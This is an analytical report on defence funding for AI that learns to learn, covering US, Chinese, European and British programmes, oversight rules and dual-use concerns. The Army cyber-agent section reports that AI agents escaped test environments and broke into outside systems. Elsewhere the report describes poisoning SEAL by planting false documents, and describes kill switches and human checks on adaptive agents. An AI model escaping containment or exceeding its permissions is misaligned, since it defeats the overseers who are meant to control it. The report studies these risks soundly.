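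In a second test, a model with one billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. This time the model used self-edits to choose how to generate extra practice examples and which training settings to use. The success rate was 72.5% with SEAL, 20% when the model wrote self-edits without outer-loop training, and 0% with in-context learning alone. The researchers had picked a small set of puzzles that the model could solve with suitable settings, so the result is weak evidence of how well SEAL would work on harder ones.

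SEAL does not solve catastrophic forgetting. As the model learned a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones got steadily worse. The method is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test a single self-edit. It needs questions with known answers to tell good edits from bad ones, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet in military use, because intercepted documents do not come with such questions and answers. An enemy could also plant a false document for the model to turn into its own training data.

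The paper's acknowledgements list the Army Research Office and the Air Force's AI Accelerator among its sponsors. Defence agencies therefore still support basic work on learning to learn, but the researchers started with models that companies had already trained. The main test used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Agents that defend Army networks

The Army has a strong reason to let agents act quickly in cyber defence, because attackers also use AI and human analysts cannot keep up with the data from the Army's sensors. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people. It started with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and by October had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

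The agents first train and operate in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. People check their work and retrain them, then gradually let them into the Army's real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says the team treats each agent like a human beginner and relaxes its restrictions as it learns. "Retrain" might mean changing the weights or only rewriting the instructions, but either way a person is involved in each change from one version to the next.

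Eubank says none of the agents has strayed so far. The assurance matters because AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. The comparison with a human recruit is limited because a person who does ten tasks well will probably do the eleventh sensibly, while an agent may fail on a task that looks almost the same to its supervisor as the earlier ones.

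A second effort, Project Griffin, is meant to give the Army agents that respond to cyberattacks automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes the controls required in the Army's call for bids. The system must log every action and let administrators set how confident it has to be before it takes a given kind of action. The Army also wants an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds.

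Suppose an agent is 96% confident that an attacker controls a laptop. It would disconnect the laptop if the threshold for doing so were 90%, but wait for a person if it were 98%. A higher threshold means fewer mistaken disconnections but gives a real attacker more time. Retraining may change how often the agent is right when it is 96% confident, so administrators would have to check their thresholds again. The undo function can reconnect the laptop, but that would not by itself remove a wrong lesson from the agent's memory.

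Army officials also worry that an enemy could attack the agents themselves, and that the cost of running them could grow out of control. More than 100 companies applied. By mid-October the Army had narrowed the field to two and was about to name them. Its principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, wants the agents to work with a human operator for now, but has not ruled out letting them act alone later.

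### What Congress asked about artificial general intelligence

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AI systems much more advanced than these. The defence act for 2026 ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025, reproduced by AGORA). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

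The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, study what adversaries are doing, and propose ways for people to override the systems. The section lists agents and brain-inspired computing among the technologies to examine, but does not mention lifelong learning. It also does not define AGI, so the committee is left to decide whether a model that stops learning when its training ends could qualify.

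The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, stressing the committee's importance for competition with China and asking for a staff briefing within 60 days, as his office reports in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found nothing public by 30 June to show that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so this is only weak evidence of inaction. Basumallik and colleagues are more concerned that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Busy members could hand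 the work to junior staff, who would write something acceptable and avoid the difficult disagreements.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and programmes stay the same, so the new name does not show that the planning has begun.

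### The dispute with Anthropic

Buying models from companies also raises the question of who decides what the military may do with them. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of its model Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused on 26 February. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

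Both sides could accept that the military must obey the law, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could add its own limits. Under the Pentagon's wording, the only limit on use is the law, which the government is the first to interpret. Anthropic's terms would have kept the two uses prohibited even if the government decided they were legal.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which ruled differently.

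In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026), she found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating it a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order still let the Pentagon drop Claude and choose another supplier, but that the government could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company.

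On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The case concerned a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems posed a risk that the law covers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to the same article. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense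 contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

That argument has merit, since contractors often restrict how customers may use their products, and refusing to drop a restriction is different from sabotage. The Pentagon's practical concern is also real, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that its supplier's terms will not rule out a lawful operation. But the Pentagon could meet that need by choosing another supplier, which even Judge Lin's order allowed.

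In September, after the 180 days had run out, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. The eight companies in the May agreements are supplying their technology "for lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic rejected, although the announcement does not show whether any of them kept limits of their own. Suppliers now face more pressure to accept such terms because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

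The full court had apparently not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court steps in, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

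## What are China, Europe and the United Kingdom funding?

China's military universities publish research on recognising radar and radio targets from a few examples. The European Union has given nearly €18.5 million to a project on military AI that its users can teach. The most detailed British document is a set of rules, which covers AI that keeps learning in service. None of this material shows such a system in use.

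### Chinese research on radar and radio targets

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own universities, whose researchers often publish in English. *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (Zhao, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Defense Technology, is about recognising targets in radar images from limited samples. *A Method for Few-Shot Radar Target Recognition Based on Multimodal Feature Fusion* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2025), from the Space Engineering University in Beijing, combines different kinds of radar data, including the frequencies at which a target naturally resonates.

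Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish individual radio transmitters using a few recordings. They used a shallow network because a deep one can memorise a small set of examples instead of learning what they have in common. One co-author's address is "Unit 31683" in Lanzhou, the kind of number that PLA units use in public. This suggests the unit was interested in the method, but not that the unit uses it.

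*CROF-Net* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how such methods work. The team, based mainly at the Naval Aviation University in Yantai, wanted to identify vehicles and ships from range profiles. A range profile is a row of numbers showing how strongly each part of a target reflects radar, from nearest to farthest. Real profiles of another country's equipment are scarce. Researchers can simulate as many as they need, but simulated profiles differ from real ones. A network trained only on simulations identified 30.5% of real profiles from ten types of vehicle, compared with 10% for guessing.

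CROF-Net narrows the gap in four ways:

1. It shifts and stretches the simulated profiles so that their average and spread at each point match those of the few real ones.
2. It makes extra training examples by hiding parts of the real profiles or adding interference.
3. It fine-tunes the network on the real profiles and pulls each class towards the centre of its real examples.
4. It can give one class several centres, because a ship looks different to a radar from different angles.

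The adjustment to the simulated profiles uses the formula

x′ = μ_real + λσ_real(x − μ_sim)/σ_sim,

where μ is the average at one point of the profile, σ is the spread (standard deviation) and λ widens the result slightly. Suppose the simulated values at one point average 0.20 with a spread of 0.05, and the real ones average 0.30 with a spread of 0.10. A simulated value of 0.25 is one spread above its average, so with λ = 1 it becomes 0.40, one spread above the real average. With only five real profiles, the real average and spread are rough estimates.

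The table shows the percentage of vehicle profiles that each method identified. GDBN-MAML and TSML are rival methods that use meta-learning.

| Method | 1 real example per class | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROF-Net, real examples only | 56.0 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| CROF-Net, with simulations | 62.3 | 72.8 | 84.1 |
| GDBN-MAML | 61.1 | 65.9 | 72.5 |
| TSML | 48.2 | 62.2 | 70.1 |

Training on all the real profiles gave 90.6%, so ten examples per class and a simulator closed most of the gap. CROF-Net has no outer loop, and with five or ten examples it clearly beat both meta-learning methods. With a single example it was barely ahead of GDBN-MAML. The team chose some of CROF-Net's settings from tests on the same datasets, which may have inflated its scores.

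Interference lowered accuracy considerably. On noisy profiles, the version with simulations and five clean examples per class scored 56.4%. Replacing the clean examples with five noisy ones raised the score to 67.6%, compared with 62.3% from training on every clean real profile without simulations. A few noisy examples can therefore help more than many clean ones. This also means that an enemy's new form of jamming could reduce accuracy until the system was trained on examples of it.

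CROF-Net scored 83.4% on real echoes from six vessels when given five examples of each, only slightly ahead of the best rival at 81.5%. The only vessel the paper describes in detail was a 15-metre fishing boat in 0.2-metre waves. A warship in rough seas, with a crew trying to avoid recognition, would be a much harder test.

Xu and colleagues say that this kind of recognition supports air defence and precision guidance, but their results come from stored data rather than equipment in service. Qu, Zhang and colleagues, from a civilian university in Shandong, also treat the field as immature. In *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (2025), they review methods for separating the mixed pulses of several radars and list meta-learning among the "emerging frontiers". They name unfamiliar radars and real-time use as open problems, and warn that a model may assign an unknown signal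 to the most similar known class.

### What the PLA asks companies for

The PLA's purchase requests are a better guide to what it wants than university papers are. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. None was for a major weapons system, and many were probably for trials or prototypes.

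Some of the requests are relevant to learning from little data or adapting to an enemy. One was for software to detect and analyse ultra-shortwave radio signals using weak supervision, which means training on rough or incomplete labels. DARPA's Learning with Less Labels programme addressed a similar shortage of labelled data. The PLA also asked for "intelligent algorithms" to resist jamming, but a model that stops learning once trained could meet that description.

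The request that came closest to learning during use was for a command system that would support reinforcement learning and "online feedback". It also mentions "simulation models", along with control and data, so the learning might take place only in a simulator.

Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique, because many were too vague or involved several techniques, so their study cannot show what share of Chinese demand is for adaptive systems. They used a language model to help select and translate the documents, and checked its work on a subset. They also caution that a request does not show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted it.

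CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA were the leading recipients. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, 1,222 (78%) won only one, which is consistent with the PLA trying out many suppliers. Dividing the awards by the requests would not give a success rate, because the two studies used different sets of documents.

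### Chinese interest in general-purpose models

Like the Pentagon, the PLA wants to use general-purpose models built by civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found PLA requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out an "intelligent attack".

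The PLA appears to favour DeepSeek, but counts of the requests for it differ. Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents in six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The Chinese defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use.

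DeepSeek releases models that anyone can download, so a PLA unit or its contractor can run and fine-tune one without the company's help. DeepSeek therefore has little power to enforce limits on military use, whereas Anthropic could refuse to change the terms of its contract with the Pentagon.

McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, commercial labs rather than the government are developing China's most capable models. The purchase requests are evidence that the PLA wants to apply these models, not that it has a programme to build artificial general intelligence. McFaul and Bresnick also argue for tighter limits on China's access to American chips, so they may have favoured examples of the most alarming uses.

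### Europe's projects on frugal learning

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development by companies and institutes in several countries. One topic in its 2021 calls was "Frugal learning for rapid adaptation of AI systems", under which it funded a project called Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence (FaRADAI). The European Union's *FaRADAI* (2022) defines frugal learning as a system's ability to adapt and learn from its surroundings, including its users, at reasonable cost and without help from expert developers.

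This is a more ambitious goal than cutting the number of labels, because it also takes the engineer out of the process. The result is harder to check than the routines that officers taught DARPA's PAL software. A soldier who shows a target recogniser ten pictures of a new vehicle cannot easily tell whether the recogniser has learned the shape of the vehicle or the colour of the field behind it.

*FARADAI*, from the Italian partner CNIT, gives a reason for accepting this difficulty. Armed forces now have to give developers their data to get a better system, which is a problem when the data is sensitive. A system that learns from its users could let the armed forces keep that data to themselves.

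FaRADAI received nearly €18.5 million for three and a half years, according to ELKH's *SZTAKI developing artificial intelligence for defense purposes*. The Greek research institute CERTH leads 35 organisations from 13 countries, including Germany's Fraunhofer research network and companies from the arms groups Rheinmetall, Thales and Naval Group. The grant averages about €5.3 million a year, compared with about $30 million a year for PAL, and roughly €530,000 per organisation over the whole project.

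A second project, KOIOS, also aims for models that adapt quickly where data is scarce. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Knowledge Extraction, Machine Learning and other AI approaches* lists the planned outputs as a simulation framework, a set of military use cases, measures of frugality and robustness, and experiments that others can repeat. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center says the project will adapt its methods to situations supplied by users without technical expertise.

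Frugality is hard to measure. Suppose one system needs only 20 labelled pictures to learn to recognise a new vehicle but requires a large computer to process them, while another needs 200 pictures but runs on a laptop. The first is more frugal with data and the second with equipment. Anyone designing a common measure would have to decide which matters more for a given mission, and DARPA's experience with transfer ratios shows how much that choice can affect the result.

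KOIOS was one of four AI projects that together received more than €25.57 million, according to Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*. That sum understates AI funding from the 2021 calls because it excludes FaRADAI. In total, 61 projects received €1.2 billion from the calls, according to the University of Bergamo's *KOIOS*. FaRADAI's grant was 1.5% of that total, about average for a project.

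These descriptions cover the projects' aims and are weak evidence of their results. Indra's *FaRADAI* presents the work as a research basis for technology that industry could adopt in future systems. The fund has continued to support military AI. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) described new calls that include a technological challenge to improve AI for tactical situational awareness, meaning a unit's knowledge of what is happening around it.

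### British rules for AI that learns

If users can teach a system in the field, somebody has to check what it has learned. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, addresses this directly. It applies to the ministry's AI from early research to disposal, and separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do.

| Situation | What JSP 936 asks for | Status |
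|---|---|---|
| Planning a system that will learn in service | Explain how to control and check the learning | Should |
| Reusing or retraining a model | Make sure the person who owns the risk understands the model's known errors and limits | Must |
| Updating a model | Test old and new behaviour, including for catastrophic forgetting | Must |
| Using a system | Monitor its performance and whether conditions still match those it was designed for | Must |
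| Using a system intended to change | Have procedures to ensure that its behaviour stays acceptable | Must |
| Finding an unacceptable ethical risk | Halt development or use safely until the risk is under control | Must |

Suppose a sonar classifier knows 20 kinds of object and learns a 21st. Under JSP 936, testers have to check all 21, not just the new one. They can do this if engineers update the model once a month. But if the classifier changes its weights after every object it meets on a ten-hour mission, there is no obvious time to test it. It could save the changes in a trial copy until it returned to base, but that would be close to offline retraining.

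JSP 936 does not ban learning in service, but it lists adaptive behaviour among the things that make AI hard to assure. Teams must not adopt AI where such problems create too much risk. The policy sets no figure for how much forgetting is tolerable. Most systems in DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme fell short on keeping old skills, so a strict reading of the British rule would exclude them.

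Projects with the highest ethical risk need approval from one of the ministry's most senior officials, and in exceptional cases from ministers. Lower levels of management can approve less risky ones. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI ethics and send in an annual statement of assurance.

The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The document says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The rules are therefore good evidence of what the ministry wants, but not of how its present systems behave. JSP 936 is not a funding programme, so it gives no figures for research spending.

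The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, has also published guidance on checking AI, including *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). *Principles into Practice*, part of an online guide made with Dstl, gives online learning as an example of how a system might adapt once deployed. British policy thus allows for systems to keep learning in service, provided a team can show that it has the learning under control.

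### What outsiders can find out

Probasco and colleagues think China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes such specific requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. The requests are no longer online, and CSET does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers who want to check a quotation have to ask CSET. University papers are easier to check, especially when they use public datasets, but they describe methods, not the equipment the PLA has in service.

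The European Union is most open about who takes part and what they are supposed to do. Because many organisations share each project, an outsider can also compare their accounts. The Munich page gives November 2025 as the planned end date for KOIOS, while Mitiga Solutions' *KOIOS* gives April 2026, which may reflect an extension. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so its transparency rules do not make the remaining details public.

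In Britain, anyone can read the rule about testing for catastrophic forgetting, but not the toolkit that teams use to assess ethical risks. *Supporting Resources*, from the same online guide, says that this toolkit, the second part of JSP 936, is not publicly available. The published part also replaces references to some other policies with "extant internal policy". The UK Ministry of Defence did publish a report in 2025 on how its senior officers for responsible AI are applying the rules.

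Published American research is the most useful for judging whether lifelong learning works, because the Lifelong Learning Machines programme released detailed scores, including failures. But the performance of American jammers is as secret as that of Chinese ones. The number of known programmes in each country partly reflects how much it publishes, so it is a poor guide to which country is ahead.

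## What makes this research dual-use, and how much does that matter?

Research is dual-use when it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both protection and harm. Learning to learn is an extreme case, because its methods are meant to work on tasks that their inventors never considered. This makes the methods hard to control. It also limits how much a military funder adds, since civilian researchers want the same methods and have far more money. Particular trained systems, and the pace of AI research as a whole, are more worrying than published defence papers.

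### Why a learning method is hard to sort

Governments usually control weapons technology by defining in technical terms what the controls cover. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, sets its strictest limits on rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An inspector can check a rocket against those numbers.

An inspector has nothing similar to check in a learning method. In MAML's formula, the task appears only as a loss, Lᵢ. The outer loop produces a good starting point for recognising diseases if the losses come from photographs of skin, and for recognising targets if they come from radar images of tanks. The formula and most of the code are the same in both cases. DARPA introduced Learning with Less Labels with a civilian example, a speech recogniser that may need retraining because a room's acoustics have changed. A navy has the same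 problem when its sonar moves into warmer water.

Military and civilian work become easier to tell apart as a method turns into a product. A recogniser trained on classified radar images has an obvious military purpose, and a jammer has almost no civilian use. General-purpose models are the exception, because even the finished product suits almost any task.

Technology also moves in both directions between companies and the armed forces, though far more now flows from companies to the armed forces. Siri grew out of DARPA's assistant programme and ended up on the iPhone. In the other direction, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the Pentagon's May agreements with eight AI companies under "Driving American AI dominance". The companies' best-known models were already on sale to the public.

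### Do published methods help rivals and armed groups?

The worry about publishing defence research assumes that rivals can use it, that they would not otherwise have it, and that it helps attackers more than defenders.

Rivals can clearly use published research on meta-learning. The Office of Naval Research helped to pay for MAML, and nine years later Chinese naval researchers compared their radar recogniser, CROF-Net, with a method called GDBN-MAML. Judging by its name, that method builds on MAML, so American naval money would have contributed indirectly to a benchmark for Chinese naval research. But CROF-Net did better without meta-learning, and the scarce resource was real radar data, which a published paper on learning methods does not supply. An armed group with few engineers would probably get more from a model it could download than from a published method.

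The claim that rivals would otherwise lack these methods is much weaker. Schmidhuber proposed the basic idea in 1987, and OpenAI got a form of it in GPT-3 by training a model to predict text. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, cited in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also provides some evidence against the claim. It found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. This finding applies only partly to AI, because a Soviet engineer with an American paper still had to build the machine, whereas researchers today often publish working code with their papers.

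Open publication also helps defenders. The Lifelong Learning Machines programme published its failures, so buyers of adaptive systems know which faults to look for. British defence testers have to check updated models for catastrophic forgetting, a fault that researchers described and measured in published work.

However, few-shot learning is most useful to whoever has the least data. MAML's lead over ordinary fine-tuning, for example, shrank when both had more pictures to learn from. A small force with a handful of labelled images may gain a lot from such a method, while a country with millions gains little, so publishing it may narrow the gap between strong and weak forces. Whether that is good depends on who the weaker forces are, because it would help a terrorist group as well as Ukraine.

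### Does defence demand feed an arms race?

Another worry is that armed forces pay for adaptive systems, rivals do the same in response, and both sides end up with weapons less predictable than either wanted. A simple model shows when this would happen.

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to field a weapon that learns. If only one side fields it, that side gains an advantage of *a* and the other loses the same amount. Any side that fields the weapon also loses *r*, because the weapon sometimes fails in ways that hurt that side's own forces. The table shows the result for one side.

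| | Rival holds back | Rival fields it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −a |
| Field it | a − r | −r |

Whatever the rival does, fielding the weapon changes a side's result by *a* − *r*. If *a* is 10 and *r* is 4, both sides field it and end up at −4, although both would be at 0 if neither did. If *r* is 12, neither side fields it.

Supporters of the research reply that falling behind carries its own risk. They are right in the model, where a side that holds back alone loses *a*. But the rival can make the same argument, and when both sides act on it, both end up at −4. The risk of falling behind is a good reason for a state to join a race, but it doesn't show that the race makes anyone safer.

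They also reply that armed forces prize reliability, or in other words that *r* is large. The public record supports this so far, since it includes no system in service that learns on board during a mission. But *r* covers only the damage to a commander's own side. If a weapon misidentifies a bus, the passengers' deaths do not count towards *r* unless law or politics makes the commander answer for them. War can also raise *a* quickly, and a government that talks of "dominance" probably already thinks *a* is large.

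Much of the research on learning to learn helps engineers update frozen models, which weakens the worry that it will lead to weapons that keep learning. An army that can retrain its drones in two days has less reason to want drones that retrain themselves. Funding for this research could therefore reduce demand for the least predictable systems, depending on which part of the field it supports.

### Could better learners speed up AI research itself?

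The most far-reaching worry is that AI systems doing AI research could create a feedback loop, in which a better learner helps build an even better one faster than people can check the results. This argument depends on AI already doing a large share of the research, and there is now good evidence that it does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a regular measure of this share. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

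A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

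KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The 26% therefore depends on where the rating model drew the line between leading and collaborating. Anthropic's own model did the rating, so an outside check would be valuable.

AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly. If the rest continued at its old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the overall pace, the remaining work would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast, which is possible because AI helps with most of it.

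METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking for such a speed-up at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

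People still disagree about how dangerous the speed-up is. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Faster research can also improve safety, but only if someone directs it to that purpose. In a sample week in July, safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research, Reuters reported. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. The company called these figures conservative because, when work served safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

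The weakest part of the argument is the link between this feedback and defence research. The closest defence-funded projects, Data-Driven Discovery of Models and SEAL, worked only with modest models, and there is no public evidence that either contributed much to the acceleration at Anthropic. The armed forces are more likely to benefit from this faster progress than to cause it, because they buy the resulting models.

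### How much does defence money add?

A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the Pentagon pays for a method that appears in 2027, and a civilian laboratory would have published it in 2028, the grant's benefits and harms are those of having the method a year earlier.

Without defence funding, general methods would probably arrive only a little later, since many well-funded civilian laboratories now work on the same problems. A method for recognising a hostile radar from a few pulses could take much longer, because few companies would do the work without a military customer, but it is also of little use to anyone else. Defence funding therefore tends to make the most difference to the least general results.

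Military funding can add more to a field that others neglect. The Transfer Learning programme helped pay for early work on training neural networks with graphics processors, before companies invested heavily in it. A small grant at that stage may have had more effect on civilian AI than a much larger one would have now.

Recent Pentagon budgets seem to be moving away from research into general methods. AIP's *The Week of Jan 19, 2026* (2026) reports that congressional negotiators proposed $149 billion for the Pentagon's research, development and testing in 2026, a rise of 4%. *Pentagon Cuts Basic Research 5% as Defense AI Budget Hits $13.4 Billion* (Griffin, 2026) reports that support for basic research at universities fell by nearly 5%, while AI and autonomy got their own budget line of $13.4 billion. Of that, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for vessels and $1.2 billion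 for integrating AI. If these figures are right, the Pentagon is funding less of the general research that rivals could copy, but more machines that could feed an arms race.

### What the existing controls cover

American policy on open research is still based on National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to product development and work that companies keep to themselves. Under the directive, the results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work and decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

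The Pentagon has confirmed more than once its policy that the results of fundamental research should be unrestricted. AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* includes one memorandum confirming this. The Federation of American Scientists reported another memorandum, from Under Secretary Ashton Carter, that was nearly identical to one from 2008. The federation could not see what had prompted Carter's memorandum.

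The directive's protection is incomplete, however. It forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can add new restrictions by law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

Other controls apply as research gets closer to a product.

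| What somebody wants to share | Example | Usual American control |
|---|---|---|
| A general method | A university paper on meta-learning | None |
| Unclassified military detail | A test report on a radar recogniser | Distribution statement |
| Secret data, or a model trained on it | A recogniser trained on classified images | Classification |
| Military equipment | A jammer | Export licence |

A distribution statement is a label on a Pentagon technical document that sets out who may receive it. Statement A allows public release. Statements B to F limit the document to narrower groups, such as government agencies and their contractors. A project can therefore publish its algorithm under Statement A and restrict the report on how well the algorithm recognises a particular missile launcher.

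Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and telling a foreign student about a controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Fundamental research is exempt, as COGR (2001), an association of research universities, explained. A Chinese student at an American university can therefore work on an open meta-learning project. The exemption generally depends on the researchers being free to publish, so a project can lose it if a sponsor demands a veto over publication.

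In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to extend export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but not to models that anyone can download. The department announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule relied on a measurable quantity, much like the range of a rocket. Better learning methods would weaken such a limit over time, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

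The largest recent changes concern research security, which restricts partners and funding rather than results. In January 2026 the Department of War barred fundamental research awards to companies on an official list of Chinese military companies, according to its *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The department also ordered a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks of awards, and automated vetting where practical. An updated matrix from the Department of War (2026) helps officials decide what safeguards a proposal needs before they fund it.

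Later in the year the Department of War ordered 30 universities to review their ties to listed foreign institutions by 31 August or risk losing eligibility for federal research money. The review covered suspected links to 130 institutes in Russia, China and Iran, some of them civilian universities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*. In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 had dealt with the ties it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions" in total, some involving institutions not on the list.

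Supporters see these rules as necessary for defence. Giordano and DiEuliis (2026), in *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, welcomed the January measures and called security and innovation equal foundations of national defence. Higher-education groups opposed the audits, according to The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026). Experts quoted in China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) warned that adding prominent Chinese universities to the list would substantially harm American research. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but the harm is plausible because many researchers in the field are Chinese.

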